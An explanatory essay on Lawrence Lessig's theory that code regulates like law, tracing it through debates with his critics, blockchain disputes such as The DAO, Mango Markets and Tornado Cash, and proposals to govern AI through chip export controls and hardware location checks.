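# "Code is law": Lessig's theory of regulation by architecture and its place in AI governance

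## What Lessig meant by "code is law"

"Code is law" sums up a theory of regulation that the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig set out in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. It holds that the software and hardware of a computer network limit what people can do there, much as statutes do, so the public has a stake in how engineers design them. Lessig wrote about the Internet of the 1990s. Blockchain developers later adopted the slogan for their own purposes, and proposals to govern artificial intelligence through chips and computing power raise the same questions he asked about browsers and copy protection.

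In the mid-1990s many people who wrote about the Internet believed that governments could not control what happened there. John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, told governments in a 1996 manifesto that they had no sovereignty online. Lessig (2006) recalled in *Code version 2.0*, the second edition of the book, that these writers thought the network's very nature would defeat any government's attempt to regulate it. Users were anonymous and spread across dozens of jurisdictions.

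Judge Frank Easterbrook had a different reason for thinking the subject empty. At a University of Chicago conference on cyberspace law, he told specialists that their field made as little sense as a "law of the horse", since many disputes involve horses but that does not make horses a field of law. Lessig (1999) replied in *The Law of the Horse* that the Internet deserved study because it showed how much regulation in general comes from sources other than law. Lessig was not the first to notice this, and he credited two predecessors. The legal scholar Joel Reidenberg had written of a "lex informatica", a body of rules that technology imposes, and William Mitchell, an architect by training, had called code the law of cyberspace.

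### Four kinds of constraint

Lessig described four kinds of constraint on a person who is about to do something, and called them modalities of regulation. Law is a command backed by the threat of a penalty, such as a fine for driving over 55 miles an hour. Social norms also carry penalties, but a community imposes them rather than a court; someone who brought up politics in a 1990s knitting newsgroup could expect abuse from the other members. Markets constrain through price. Architecture is the physical or digital world as people find it, whether or not anyone made it that way. A wall stops a snoop from seeing into the next room, and a highway with train tracks beside it keeps two neighbourhoods apart. Online, the architecture is code, by which Lessig meant the network's software and hardware and the rules built into them. For example, a site that requires a password keeps out everyone who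 lacks one.

These constraints also differ in timing, a point that Lessig left to a footnote. Law penalises people after they act, if at all, as when a driver breaks the speed limit. Norms also penalise afterwards, although people who have absorbed a norm hold themselves back beforehand. Price and architecture constrain people as they act, as a brick wall does. People can disobey a law, and someone can then judge their disobedience, but a wall allows neither. Where architecture is strong enough, law has nothing to add. Legislatures pass special statutes against stealing cars and planes but not skyscrapers, because nobody can carry a skyscraper off.

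How far a government can regulate behaviour in a place, which Lessig called regulability, depends heavily on the place's architecture. *Code version 2.0* gives the example of a rule that no child in Pennsylvania may view pornography. To enforce it, the state has to know whether a user is a child, whether the user is in Pennsylvania, and what the user is looking at. The Internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, supplied none of this in 1995, but universities had built different networks on top of them. At the University of Chicago anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and go online anonymously, because the provost, a free-speech scholar, had decided that the university should protect anonymous speech as the First Amendment does. Harvard Law School admitted only registered machines and monitored what each one did. A government would have found it much easier to enforce a rule at Harvard,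 and the difference came from decisions by two administrators.

### Law that works through the other constraints

A legislature can command people directly, or it can use law to influence their behavior by changing norms, prices or architecture. Lessig called the second approach indirect regulation, and his standard example is smoking. A legislature that wants people to smoke less can regulate directly by banning smoking. It can also act indirectly by taxing cigarettes, which works through the market, or by paying for advertisements that turn opinion against smoking. Or it can order manufacturers to cut the nicotine, which changes the cigarette's architecture and makes it less addictive. Each method has its own drawbacks, and governments usually combine them.

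Regulating through architecture is sometimes cheaper than punishing people. Lessig compared two ways to stop thefts of car radios. Life imprisonment might deter thieves, but it would be expensive and far out of proportion to the crime. A security code that ties each radio to one car makes a stolen radio useless. Here the cheaper method is also the decent one, but Lessig warned against counting on that. A life sentence for illegal parking would be very efficient, since hardly anyone would risk it, but it would still be barbaric.

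The kids-mode browser, his most detailed proposal, applies indirect regulation to the Internet. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is ten years old. A website in the 1990s could not, and Congress had twice tried to keep online pornography from minors by statute. The courts stopped both attempts. In Lessig's view the first statute covered too much speech and the second put its burden on adults. His alternative would work like this:

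1. The law orders browser makers to add a "kids-mode", with a password that stops a child from leaving it.
2. A parent switches the mode on. From then on the browser signals to every site that the user is a minor, and it sends no identifying data.
3. A site that receives the signal must block material that is legally "harmful to minors". It must also refrain from collecting identifying data beyond what it needs to answer the request, and must delete even that within a set number of days.
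4. To check compliance, the FBI runs a program that browses the web in kids-mode and flags adult material on any site that lets it in. An investigator then reviews the results.

The signal conveys only that the user is a minor. Adults don't have to prove anything, nobody builds a database of identities, and the site never learns which child is using it. Yet a rule against serving minors goes from almost unenforceable to fairly easy to enforce, because a site can no longer claim it couldn't tell who was a minor. The statute increases regulability without ordering children to do anything. Lessig thought the plan practical because two companies made 90 percent of browsers, so the government would know whom to instruct. It would help only in homes where a parent wanted the control and turned it on.

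### Two tests, and a limit

Legislatures can regulate badly through code, and Lessig proposed two tests for identifying when they do. Under the test of transparency, people must be able to tell that the government is regulating them, since otherwise they cannot vote against it. A speed bump regulates through architecture but passes the test, because drivers know that the government put it there to slow them down. Lessig contrasted it with a set of low bridges on Long Island. According to Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, which Lessig drew on, Moses built the bridges to block buses, so that Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, could not easily reach the public beaches. Historians dispute the story. If it is true, the bridges fail the test, because people passing under them could not tell that they were built to keep anyone out.

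Code can hide a policy more easily than physical structures can. AOL, a large online service at the time, limited its chat rooms to 23 people. Lessig argued that users were likely to see this limit as a fact about the medium, though a programmer could just as easily have set it at 230. A government that hid its own choices in such software would escape blame for them.

The other test is whether a rule or design is over-inclusive, meaning that it controls more than its justification covers. The kids-mode signal and a general digital ID, which certifies the holder's name, age, sex and citizenship, could both keep minors off adult sites. But once most users carry the ID, a government can make access to anything depend on citizenship or residence, and protecting children from pornography doesn't justify that. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, a short magazine essay,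 Lessig described an alternative certificate that would prove a single fact, such as being an adult, and withhold the rest. He contrasted it with "one-card-shows-all" designs, which reveal everything on the card whenever anyone checks one item.

His second example was already law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it a felony to break the technical locks that publishers put on digital works. Copyright law allows some copying without permission under the doctrine of fair use, so a critic may quote a work and a comedian may parody it. On Lessig's reading, the ban applied even to someone who broke a lock to make fair use of a work, so the law protected the lock more strongly than the work behind it. Congress could have avoided this problem by counting circumvention against a defendant only in a prosecution for actual infringement. The ban passed the test of transparency, because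 Congress enacted it openly, but it still reached too far.

Lessig conceded in a footnote that his examples assume closed code, which companies distribute without the source text others would need to change it. Users of open code can read the program and remove any feature the government ordered, so a world that runs mainly on open software is harder to regulate. How much this matters depends on who wants the feature gone. A parent who has turned on kids-mode has no reason to remove it, but many people would happily delete a copy-protection lock.

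### Three claims in one slogan

The slogan combines three claims that need separate defences. The descriptive claim is that code constrains behaviour. Lessig admitted that code and law differ. People can usually recognise a law as a deliberate expression of their society's values, but a piece of software may not express any such values. He set these differences aside because he was comparing tools of control, and for that purpose it is enough that both change what people do.

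Lessig also argued that people can choose the code. He called the mistake of inferring how a network must be from how it happens to be "is-ism". Those who thought the Internet ungovernable described the network of 1995 accurately, but they wrongly assumed that its design could not change, as the Harvard network showed.

Lessig argues that the public should share in the choice. His best argument comes from copyright. For printed books, fair use survives because a court will refuse to penalise someone who quotes. A publisher whose software controls how often a customer can open a book, or whether she can copy a passage, can enforce those limits without a court, and has little incentive to program in an exception that earns nothing. Lessig gave a similar warning about contracts that software enforces. Private design can therefore cancel a public right without anyone having voted on it. Lessig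 would let the market develop first and then hold its products to constitutional values, rather than have the state write the software. He also had a low opinion of the American government of his day, which he compared in *Code version 2.0* to a doctor carrying a vial of leeches.

### Post's objection

David Post, a law professor at Temple University, had helped spread the idea that territorial governments could not govern the Internet. In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, Post (2000) accepted that code constrains people and that its designers build values into it, but he rejected the conclusion that those values should therefore be chosen collectively.

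The quarrel between Lessig and Post arose over efforts to block junk mail. Private groups published blacklists of mail servers that spammers could exploit, and Internet providers who used the lists discarded mail from those servers. According to Lessig, one such group blacklisted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1998, and Hewlett-Packard stopped accepting MIT's mail. MIT was planning to bounce Hewlett-Packard's mail in return when the blacklisting group's network provider disconnected it. Lessig called such blacklisting vigilantism and wanted a law on spam. Post defended a similar blacklist as the work of activists and thought it a perfectly reasonable way to make policy.

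Post saw no reason to accept Lessig's assumption that commerce pushes the Internet towards a single architecture controlled by a few large companies. If many designs compete, readers who like to browse before they buy will go to the seller who lets them, which is why ordinary bookshops allow it. Post also argued that a choice between values need not be a political choice. The English language shapes the social life of its speakers at least as deeply as any network protocol, yet it develops through countless separate decisions by individuals and small groups, and nobody wants a ministry to plan its grammar. Before giving a collective power over code, Post wanted to know what would restrain that power, and he found no details in Lessig's book.

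Eight years later, *Demystifying Lessig* (Mayer-Schonberger, 2008) remarked that Lessig had still not responded to Post's criticism. Lessig came closest to responding in an exchange for the book's tenth anniversary in Cato Unbound (2009), the online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, where he replied to two other critics, the journalist Declan McCullagh and the policy analyst Adam Thierer. He denied McCullagh's charge that he wanted rule by "philosopher kings". He agreed that markets usually correct bad code better than governments do, and asked only for exceptions, with a high burden of proof. He again used spam as an example, arguing that without a good law, providers had turned to boycotts and crude filters that blocked a lot of legitimate mail.

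That brings Lessig much closer to Post, though the question about restraints remains open. The tests of transparency and over-inclusiveness partly answer it by limiting what a legislature may do through code. But somebody has to apply the tests, and in *Code version 2.0* Lessig trusted neither the courts nor Congress to make such choices.

He could have given a better answer to the comparison with English. Nobody owns English, and no company can change its grammar overnight for every speaker, whereas AOL could change the size of its chat rooms. Post's comparison fits code that many people maintain and that users can easily abandon. It fits less well as one supplier's share grows, and here the record is mixed. AOL had to open up its closed service to keep its customers, as Thierer pointed out in Cato Unbound. But in 2008, according to figures Mayer-Schonberger cites, Microsoft had 72 percent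 of the browser market and Google had about 80 percent of web searches.

### Mayer-Schonberger's critique

Post thought that Lessig trusted markets too little, while Mayer-Schonberger, a scholar of information policy, thought that he trusted them too much. Mayer-Schonberger read Lessig as treating citizens as customers, who will be safe as long as they have several options and know what they are choosing. Lessig's plan for privacy is an example. He first proposed giving people a property right in their personal data, which they could trade with the help of browser software, and after heavy criticism he switched to enforceable contracts. Either way, millions of individuals would have to bargain separately with well-organised companies, and a society may want to protect some data even when individuals would agree to give it up. European law instead gives people a continuing right to take part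 in deciding how others use their data. Mayer-Schonberger's objection to Lessig's remedy is serious, but if anything it supports the claim that the public should have a say in code.

Mayer-Schonberger also thinks Lessig overrates transparency, because Austrian school economists hold that unequal knowledge between traders helps drive innovation. They may be right, and this may justify a company keeping a trade secret. But Lessig's 1999 test was aimed at governments that hide mandates inside products, which the economists' argument does not justify.

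Mayer-Schonberger's deeper criticism is that Lessig's account is technologically determinist, because commerce always shapes technology and technology then shapes society. Cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, are meant to illustrate this, since Netscape invented them for commerce and ever wider tracking followed. But Netscape's engineers expected cookies to disappear when the user closed the browser. Online shops worked out how to make them last longer, and users and privacy experts grew alarmed. In 1997 the engineers issued a new standard that protected privacy better, and browsers gained controls for refusing cookies, although no regulator had threatened the companies and they had little commercial reason to act. Podcasting is a similar case. Apple built the iPod for music from CDs. In 2003 a user demonstrated a script that moved audio files from the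 Internet onto the device, and Apple added podcasts to its own software only in 2005.

These histories count against Lessig's forecast of ever tighter control more than against his theory. Engineers who rewrite a standard after complaints are choosing their code, which is what he said people could do. In the Cato Unbound exchange, he conceded that digital certificates had not become as widespread as he had expected, and he credited activist groups with preventing the worst of what he had predicted. He said the book had argued that their work was necessary. This reply is fair, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because looser control can be credited to the activists rather than counted against the forecast.

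His stronger evidence was a list of tools that had become cheap or common since 1995, such as software for inspecting network traffic and for locating users. Companies had developed these tools for commercial reasons, and governments then found uses for them. A French court, for instance, relied on location software when it required Yahoo to filter its auctions by users' location. Skilled users can get around most such controls, but Lessig answered that most people, like cows behind a wire fence, never try, so even an imperfect control can steer nearly everyone.

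## Blockchain rules as a legal order: lex cryptographia

In most of Lessig's examples, somebody controls the code. AOL could change the size of its chat rooms, and a browser maker could add a kids-mode if the law demanded one. Blockchain developers set out to build systems that no single company or government could change, and some came to think such systems needed no courts.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies. The computers add new entries in batches, called blocks, and reject any copy that one of them has altered alone. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also run smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreed transaction automatically. For example, an insurer might deposit 1,000 coins in a smart contract that covers a farmer against drought. At the end of June, the program reads the month's rainfall from a weather service.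 It sends the coins to the farmer if less than ten millimetres fell, and otherwise returns them to the insurer. Neither side can stop the payment, even if they discover that the rain gauge was broken.

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) explain in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* why governments find public blockchains, which anyone may join, hard to regulate. Anyone can rebuild the network from a single surviving copy. Nobody can erase an entry once the network has recorded it, so a court order to delete it achieves little. Users act under pseudonyms, and no single operator can halt a program. Companies also run private blockchains, where a regulator can approach the known operators.

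### Wright and De Filippi's forecast

In *Decentralized Blockchain Technology and the Rise of Lex Cryptographia*, Wright and De Filippi (2015) predicted the rise of lex cryptographia, a new body of rules administered through smart contracts and decentralised organisations. In a decentralised organisation, smart contracts hold the money and count the members' votes, so the group needs no board. In the extreme case, the organisation operates without human intervention.

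The name "lex cryptographia" recalls two earlier bodies of rules. Medieval merchants who traded across borders developed their own customs, the lex mercatoria, and settled disputes in their own courts. Reidenberg's lex informatica developed alongside the Internet. According to *Blockchains and the Emergence of a Lex Cryptographia* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), in both cases a new network of exchange brought a new kind of law, and blockchains may do the same.

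The comparison with merchant law is loose because merchants' courts had judges, who could listen to a trader explain that a storm had ruined the cargo, while the drought contract has no judge to hear such an explanation. Lex informatica is a closer comparison, since it also consists of rules built into technology. But the company behind an ordinary website can rewrite its rules, and a state can order it to, whereas the rules on a public blockchain keep running whatever any one company decides.

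Wright and De Filippi expected blockchains to let people exchange money and property without paying a middleman to vouch for them, and to let organisations give their members a more direct say. They also expected government agencies and large corporations to lose some of their means of controlling what people do, which dissidents and criminals would both welcome. If an organisation consists of code that nobody owns, a court may have no one to fine. Users also run a risk, because they cannot refuse to comply with a self-executing rule and argue their case afterwards.

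In an interview with BREAKER, Wright described lex cryptographia as "creating order without law". He and De Filippi were less enthusiastic than the phrase suggests. The interview also covered smart contracts that would pay for a murder, and their 2015 article called for new thinking about how to regulate the technology. In their later book, *Blockchain and the Law*, they again urged the law to catch up.

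A state could also use the technology itself. *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (De Filippi and Hassan, 2018; first published in 2016) describes a shift from "code is law", the idea that code has the effect of law, to "law is code", in which people write the law as code from the start. A rule that a landlord must return a deposit within 21 days would be easy to convert, but a rule that the landlord may keep part of it for damage beyond reasonable wear would not, because somebody has to decide what is reasonable. De Filippi and Hassan noted that code enforces rules more efficiently than law does, but that programmers struggle to translate the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language.

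### A warning becomes a defence

Lessig used "code is law" as a warning. Among cryptocurrency traders, the phrase came to mean that anything a blockchain program allows is legitimate. *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, a DL News article, defines it this way. On Lessig's view, a theft that a program allows is a reason to change the program, whereas the traders' definition implies that it is not a theft at all.

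The traders' argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone can read a smart contract before using it, so a person who uses it consents to whatever it does.
2. The code is the whole agreement. No promise or expectation outside it counts.
3. People are bound by what they have agreed to.
4. Therefore the program's output binds everyone who used it, including those whom it surprises.

The first premise relies on a loose idea of consent, because most users cannot read the code and even its programmers often fail to foresee what it will do. The second premise is sometimes true, depending on what else a platform's operators have told its users.

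Lessig had in effect answered the third premise in 1999, when he compared code with contract. A court decides how far to enforce a contract. It may release someone who signed under a mistake, or excuse someone whom events have prevented from performing, and it will refuse to enforce a bargain that offends public policy. Software applies none of these doctrines unless a programmer has written them in. The traders' argument therefore relies on the rule that agreements bind people but leaves out the exceptions that have always come with it.

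A defender of the slogan can reply that people choose smart contracts to avoid those exceptions, which make the outcome uncertain and lawyers necessary. That choice is sensible for two experienced traders who deal in modest sums. The argument is weaker for the farmer with the broken rain gauge, and it doesn't apply to people who were never party to the contract but lose money because of it.

### The DAO

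The first large test of the slogan came in 2016. The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund built from smart contracts on Ethereum. That spring more than 10,000 people invested ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million, and were to vote on which projects to finance. Under the organisers' terms, the code prevailed over any description of it, so the second premise held about as firmly as it could.

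The code that let members withdraw their share had a flaw. It sent the money before reducing the member's recorded balance. A member could send the money to another program, which requested a second withdrawal as soon as the first arrived. Because the balance still showed the full amount, the fund paid repeatedly. On 17 June 2016 an unknown person exploited this to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into a separate account. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the ether a legitimate reward under the fund's own terms and threatened legal action against anyone who took it away.

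The fund's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing the ether from that account for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to react. They wrote a new version of the network's software that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Such a change is called a fork, because it splits the record in two if some computers refuse to adopt it. In a hurried online poll, about 87 percent of the ether voted was in favour, though the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether. Most of the network adopted the new version on 20 July, and the investors recovered their money. A minority kept running the old version, in which the attacker still had the coins, and named it Ethereum Classic.

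Supporters of the fork thought the episode proved that a blockchain belongs to the people who run it. Everybody knew what the fund was for, and in their view a programming error could not turn a theft into a fair withdrawal. Those who stayed with Ethereum Classic argued that if a majority could reverse one transaction because it disliked the result, it could reverse others, perhaps under government pressure. The system would then offer little that a bank did not.

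Both had a point, but the fork is stronger evidence against the slogan "code is law" than for it. De Filippi and colleagues distinguish rule by code, in which a company controls the software and uses it to govern, from the rule of code, in which nobody stands above the software. After The DAO, it is more accurate to say that nobody can overrule the code alone, but enough people acting together can. De Filippi and colleagues recognise this when they describe how a network changes its rules. The episode also supports Lessig's claim that people can choose their code. Post could fairly cite it too, because those who disagreed with the majority could leave and take a working copy of the network with them.

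The critics' worry about favouritism has held up better than their worry about frequent reversals. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a shared program on which many Ethereum wallets depended, freezing more than 500,000 ether, worth over $150 million. The owners had done nothing wrong, but the community declined to fork for them. Smaller networks can be more willing to fork. Gnosis Chain did so to recover $9 million lost in a hack, according to DL News. A victim's chances therefore depend on the size of the loss, on timing and on influence within the network, which a court is supposed to ignore.

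### Mango Markets

De Filippi and colleagues describe blockchains as legal orders that coexist with the state's legal order and compete with it for authority. American courts have had to decide some of these conflicts, most directly in the prosecution of Avraham Eisenberg.

Mango Markets was a lending and trading platform run by smart contracts. Users deposited cryptocurrency as collateral and borrowed against it. In October 2022 Eisenberg pushed up the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, by trading with himself and buying the token on other exchanges. Mango's software valued his position at the higher price, which let him borrow about $110 million of other users' money against it. Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

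In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated two of Eisenberg's convictions and acquitted him on the third, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Much of the decision concerned venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case where the crime took place, though some traders celebrated it as a victory for "code is law". To establish venue, prosecutors had relied on a vendor whose Manhattan staff helped to detect the manipulation, and on an investor in Poughkeepsie who could not withdraw tokens. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the judge found neither the staff's work nor the failed withdrawal to be an essential part of the crimes.

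The wire fraud acquittal did depend on the code. Fraud requires a false statement, and the judge found none. He saw no evidence that Mango required borrowers to promise repayment, and the platform had no terms of service. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and another label would have worked just as well. Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral either, because the software itself measured the collateral's value.

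This reasoning helps Eisenberg without endorsing the claim that "code is law". The judge asked whether the prosecutors had proved that Eisenberg lied, and they might have been able to if Mango had published ordinary terms of use. He also declined to treat Mango's code as permission for Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that a platform's functions can shape what its own users may expect of one another, but that the judge assessed the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. People who traded MNGO on those exchanges had never consented to Mango's code.

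Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that borrowing means intending to repay. They also cited Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They added that banks also approve loans by computer, and nobody thinks this makes it lawful to cheat them. The comparison is good but incomplete, because someone who cheats a bank's software usually types in a false income, whereas Eisenberg's tokens really did trade at the inflated price for a short while. The harder question is whether creating that price was itself a deception, and the ruling on venue left the manipulation charges unresolved. Public reports up to early December 2026 show no decision on the appeal.

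Another defendant has since tried a similar argument. A Maryland cybersecurity consultant, accused of taking about $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance through software bugs, told a judge in July 2026 that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. When the trial opened in September, his lawyer made the more conventional argument that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", Law360 reported in *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*.

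### Tornado Cash

Mango's managers paused their platform after Eisenberg's trades. Tornado Cash raised the question of what a government can do about code that nobody can pause.

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Public blockchains show every transfer between addresses, so anyone who links an address to a person can follow that person's money. A Tornado Cash user deposits coins in a common pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address, proving mathematically that they made one of the earlier deposits without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter the programs that run the pools. People used the pools for ordinary privacy, and North Korean hackers used them to launder stolen money.

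In August 2022 the US Treasury placed Tornado Cash, including the addresses of its smart contracts, on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use them. Six users sued. The sanctions statute lets the government block foreign "property", and in November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that unchangeable smart contracts are not property. The court reasoned that nobody can own them because nobody can exclude anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

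This was a larger setback for regulators than the Eisenberg ruling because it followed from the design of the code. The statute did not cover the programs because the developers had made them impossible to control. But the court was interpreting a 1977 act, which it said Congress would have to update, and it did not hold that unchangeable code is beyond the power of law.

Prosecutors meanwhile pursued Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions (Mayer Brown, *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict*, 2025). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds had passed through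 the service. The founders could no longer change the pools, but prosecutors argued that the founders had run a business around the pools, with a website that most customers used to reach them.

Storm has asked the judge to acquit him, and prosecutors want to retry him on the two undecided charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial was moved to 26 April while his motion for acquittal was still pending. A related ruling may hurt him. *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* (Harris and Saini, 2026) reports that the appeals court responsible for New York read federal money transmitter laws broadly for crypto exchanges. But exchanges usually hold their customers' money, and Storm maintains that he never controlled anyone's.

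### Where law can still reach a blockchain

The sanctions had practical effects while they lasted. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, took down the project's pages. Circle, which issues a digital dollar and can freeze it, froze the coins held at the listed addresses. Many validators, the computers that now add blocks to Ethereum, relied on services that left out transactions with those addresses, and by November 2022 more than 70 percent of new blocks came through such services. Other validators still included these transactions, a little later. Such filtering is over-inclusive in Lessig's sense, since it delays honest users who want privacy as much as it delays thieves.

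Developers are easier to find than validators, at least while they maintain a website or collect fees. A state can require them to obtain a licence, as in Storm's case, but if a developer publishes a program and has no further involvement, there is little activity left to license. Exchanges are the most dependable point of control. Most people who want to spend cryptocurrency must eventually change it into ordinary money, and an exchange that does this needs a bank account. A state can also require the exchange to check its customers' identities.

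De Filippi and colleagues call this approach regulation by code, because the law puts duties on network operators, who carry them out through software. They prefer regulation via governance, in which the state uses legal pressure to influence the norms by which a blockchain community makes its decisions. The DAO shows that such communities can correct a wrong when they want to, but also how few people may take part in the decision, and the owners of the frozen wallets might reasonably prefer that a judge decide.

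The history of the Internet supports the more ordinary method. De Filippi and colleagues recall that the Internet's pioneers also expected a decentralised network to escape the state, but a few large companies came to run much of it, and governments regulated those companies. Lessig's kids-mode likewise depended on there being only a few browser makers to instruct. The people who keep a public blockchain running are not a similarly small group, but the large exchanges come close to being one.

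## Governing AI through computing power and chips

Regulators of cryptocurrency can instruct a fairly small group of companies, the large exchanges. Advanced AI depends on an even smaller group, the firms that make its chips. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips at once. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring this computing power, or "compute".

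Two other terms overlap with compute governance. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of an AI chip or its firmware (built-in software) that reports or limits where the chip operates or what it does. Technical AI governance is a broader term, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. A chip that reports its location to a regulator fits all three terms. An export licence for chips is compute governance but not a hardware-enabled mechanism, because it requires no change to the chip. A method that lets outside auditors test a model is technical AI governance even if it doesn't involve chips. The paper excludes work that directly makes a model safer, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not technical AI governance.

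### Why regulators look to chips

The standard case for compute governance comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need data, algorithms and compute, and Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons:

- **It is detectable.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres in the world in 2023 were in the size class used to train GPT-4.
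- **It is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost.
- **It is quantifiable.** Regulators can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Few firms make it.** The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

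Researchers measure training compute in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ would occupy about 2,900.

A government could use its control over chips to see who is developing powerful AI, to direct computing power towards some projects and away from others, or to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues come closest to Lessig on enforcement, where they describe "architecting away" a chip's ability to run a prohibited computation, so that the user cannot break the rule. For example, a manufacturer could limit the connections between chips to stop anyone from combining enough of them for a very large training run.

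This resembles Lessig's theory but is not evidence of his influence, since neither Sastry and colleagues nor Reuel and colleagues cite him. On when technology should enforce law, Sastry and colleagues refer readers to Christina Mulligan's 2008 article on "perfect enforcement". They also call the hardware methods highly speculative. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and reserving such controls for harms that governments must prevent in advance.

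### Proposals for changing the chip

Aarne, Fist and Withers made an early detailed proposal in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They pointed out that other products already use much of the technology, such as phones that block unauthorised software. In the same year, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined one design for a chip that needs a renewable licence to keep working and another for a chip that can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. They suggested that chips with these features could be exempted from export controls, so a buyer might accept a restricted chip if they could not get one otherwise.

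*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a design that places a second processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. This "guarantee processor" checks whether the chip's work follows a set of rules. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers building the parts into new chips and retrofitting them to existing ones.

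The design is flexible because its operators can update the rules after the sale. This makes it practical, since nobody knows which uses of AI will need limits in five years. It also means that customers agree to rules that do not exist yet. Whoever controls the updates has the kind of power that AOL had over the size of its chat rooms, so the procedure for approving an update matters as much as the engineering. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware built to monitor the largest developers could also let someone spy on legitimate users.

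### Earlier hardware mandates

American governments have tried to regulate through hardware before, and Lessig discussed several attempts in *Code version 2.0*. In 1994 Congress ordered telephone companies to build networks that police could tap with a court order. The companies complied slowly. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission added a form of location reporting by requiring mobile carriers to be able to tell police which antenna a phone used at the start and end of a call. The mandate achieved its purpose but weakened security. In November 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some of the information that police had sought under court orders.

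A 1996 statute required television makers to install the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. By 2000, every new set above a certain size had one. But parents had to switch it on, and in a 2004 Kaiser Family Foundation survey, only 15 percent said they had ever used it.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a standard way to encrypt telephone calls, with the government keeping a copy of each chip's key. The administration relied on its own purchases to spread the chip and never made it compulsory. A researcher found a flaw in the design in 1994, few customers wanted a phone whose calls the government could decrypt, and the plan had failed within a few years.

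AI chips are more like the telephone networks than the V-chip, because a few companies can build in the controls and users need not do anything. The industry prefers to compare them with the Clipper chip. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited Clipper as a warning against building controls into processors. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China. Reber's comparison is a good argument against a remote off-switch, which an intruder might learn to use, but a much weaker one against a location check, because a chip can reveal roughly where it is without giving anyone access to its data.

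### What a location check proves

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, states that large-scale smuggling undermines these controls. Location verification is meant to reveal whether a chip has left the place where its buyer was allowed to keep it. One version uses signals called pings:

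1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the server *t* milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most 300 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres away, since the signal has travelled both ways. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom take a straight route. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

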